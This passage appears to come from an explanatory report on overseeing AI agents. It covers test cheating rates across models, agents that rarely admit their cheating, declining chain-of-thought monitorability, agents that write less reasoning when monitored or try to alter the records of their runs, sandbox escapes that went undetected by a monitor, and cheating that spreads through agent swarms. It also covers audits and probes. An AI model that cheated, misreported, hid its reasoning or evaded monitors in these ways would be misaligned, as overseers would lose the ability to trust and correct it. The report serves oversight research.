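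The previous section described a milder case, Uesato and colleagues' experiment with school maths problems. A correct answer was weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it came from the model rewarded for correct answers.

The gap between passing and solving can be much larger for agents. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with all 1,518 records audited individually. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time honestly. For some models, the overall pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but instructions made four models cheat more.

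Kouremetis did not vary the models' training, so the study can't show how much of the cheating came from training. According to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, thinks a model's tendency to cheat depends largely on how its developer trained it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

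Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the two Gemini models differ so much, knowing who developed a model doesn't help an overseer much in deciding how far to trust it.

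An agent can cheat and still report it truthfully. In July 2026, AISI tested whether models admit to cheating, using five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI cautions that this need not involve anything like a human intention to deceive, as 茄子 notes, but an overseer who relies on the answer is misled whether or not the model intended it.

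### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If this text recorded the computation behind the answer, it would be an excellent measurement, since people can read it, often before any harm is done. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in reading it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might not last.

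On a long problem, a model uses the text it writes as working memory, so the text has to contain some of the work. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that the text can look like a complete account of the computation even though its contents depend on training pressures.

The need for working memory is shrinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report AISI's tests of how easily overseers can catch a model that does something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40, according to the Chinese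 news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). (Both times are estimates of difficulty.)

This shows that the model can solve a growing range of problems without written working. Any working it does write may therefore have played no part in reaching the answer, though this doesn't show that the working is false.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues looked for the causes by measuring what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models can do more without written reasoning when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also help it do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above, and training on text that other models wrote can each increase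 a model's control over its reasoning text.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both are imperfect stand-ins for how easily an overseer can catch misbehaviour, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for catching it as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026) reaches the same conclusion about perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading laboratory to publish how perplexity relates to monitorability in its own models. If they are right, developers make this measurement less useful through the ordinary work of building better models.

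Earlier findings were more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compared OpenAI's models with others from a previous generation, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning worked much better than monitoring only actions and final outputs, and reinforcement learning did not seem to have made the reasoning much harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what their reasoning contained. By December, AISI found that newer models were better at leaving content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they rarely managed it throughout tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

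Models may also write differently when they are monitored. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being evaluated. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning in tests resembles its reasoning during real work.

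Training can push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. The quantity they aimed to increase is called mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

If a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a request, there is one bit of uncertainty about its decision. Reasoning that settles the decision removes the whole bit, and empty phrases remove none. The method doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has none to satisfy. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. All three became easier to oversee through their reasoning.

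But reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it. A model that first chose "refuse" and then wrote a justification would still score the full bit. Bakker and Anwar report that the reasoning came to matter more to the final answer, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out in any single case.

### Instruments the agent cannot alter

An overseer can avoid these problems by relying on figures that the agent does not write, as the finance manager relied on the bank's statement. For the repaired program, a separate system could run the tests, time the program and list every file that changed. The company would decide what to record before the agent starts, so that the agent can't leave out a bad result. The system would also run some tests that the agent has never seen, which will expose code written only for the visible tests. These hidden tests lose their value once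 their results are used in training, so the company has to keep some that it never uses that way.

The records must be kept where the agent cannot alter them. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs. The agents openly described these attempts in their reasoning, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

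Even an unaltered record helps only if its reader can recognise what it shows. AISI asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, even though the actions were in the record. For earlier models, the figure was less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so its undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

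AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor is often another AI. Its independence depends on what it shares with the agent it monitors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Although these agents were doing the work rather than checking it, the result is a reason not to let a monitor learn what is acceptable from the record it checks.

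### Random audits

Checking everything with independent instruments can cost as much as doing the work again. A company can instead pick some reports at random and investigate those thoroughly. Suppose 2% of an agent's reports are false and an audit always reveals whether a report is false. The chance that one audited report is sound is 0.98, and the chance that 100 are all sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of finding at least one false report is therefore:

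1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

This works even if the company doesn't know how the reports go wrong, which is its main advantage over a check designed for a particular error. It also uses real tasks, so the agent has no artificial test to recognise. But the company must choose the reports after the agent has submitted them, and the agent must not be able to predict which ones.

The number of audits needed depends heavily on the agent. If Gray Swan's cheating rates applied to a company's own tasks, which they may not, this is how many random audits would give at least a 95% chance of finding one run with cheating:

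| Model | Runs with cheating | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

A few audits can expose an agent that often misreports, but it takes hundreds to show that an agent rarely does. If 100 audits find no false reports, the true rate of false reports could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

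Audits are also rarely conclusive. If each audit has only a 50% chance of recognising a false report, the chance that 100 audits catch at least one falls from 87% to 63%. An auditor who reads only the agent's account would do worse, because a gamed or selective report is designed, or has been shaped by training, to pass that kind of reading.

Random audits can show whether an agent deserves trust, but they correct little of its work. If 200 of 10,000 reports are false, auditing 100 at random will find two of them on average and leave 198. If a single report contained an error that could ruin the company, those 100 audits would have about a 1% chance of including that report, so the company should check every report where an error could do that much damage.

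When many agents work together, it also matters how the reports to audit are sampled. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so false reports may be clustered. In an extreme case, 2% of agents would produce only false reports and the rest would produce none. Auditing 100 reports drawn at random from all the agents would still have an 87% chance of finding a false one, compared with 2% for auditing 100 reports from one randomly chosen agent.

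A company that finds a cheat should also hide it from the other agents. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

### Reading the model's internal activity

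None of these instruments shows why an agent did something. To find out, researchers can try to read the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes to produce each word. The model doesn't write these numbers as a report to anyone, so they are a more promising measurement than its account of itself.

One tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a model from the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers collect statements by the model that they know are true or false, record the internal numbers for each, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new statement, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the statement is false. Other tools translate the internal numbers into ordinary text.

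OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing going beyond monitoring written reasoning, according to draganover, so tools like these may become more important. But their reliability is hard to establish, because nobody can look up what a pattern of internal activity means the way a cardiologist can compare an outline with the heart wall. A probe also learns from examples that researchers staged or selected. If a model mentions that it might be in a test in nearly every staged case, the probe may learn to detect those mentions instead of falsehood, and then fail on real work. A translation of internal activity into text can be fluent but wrong, like any other text from a language model. And if developers trained a model to avoid triggering a probe, the probe could become unreliable as a measure, just as a test score can when a model is trained to improve it.

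The problem is worse when false reports are rare, because even a good tool can then flag more sound reports than false ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fairly good tool flags 90% of false reports and 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 reports, 200 of them false, it would flag 180 false reports and 490 sound ones. A company that relied on the tool alone would reject the 490 sound reports and accept the 20 false ones the tool missed.

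The same tool would be very useful for choosing what to audit. About 27% of the flagged reports are false, so auditing 100 of them would find around 27 false reports, compared with two in a random sample of 100. The company would still have to audit some unflagged reports, because otherwise it would never learn that the tool had stopped working. It would need many of these audits, since only 20 of the other 9,330 reports are false and 100 audits would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding any of them.
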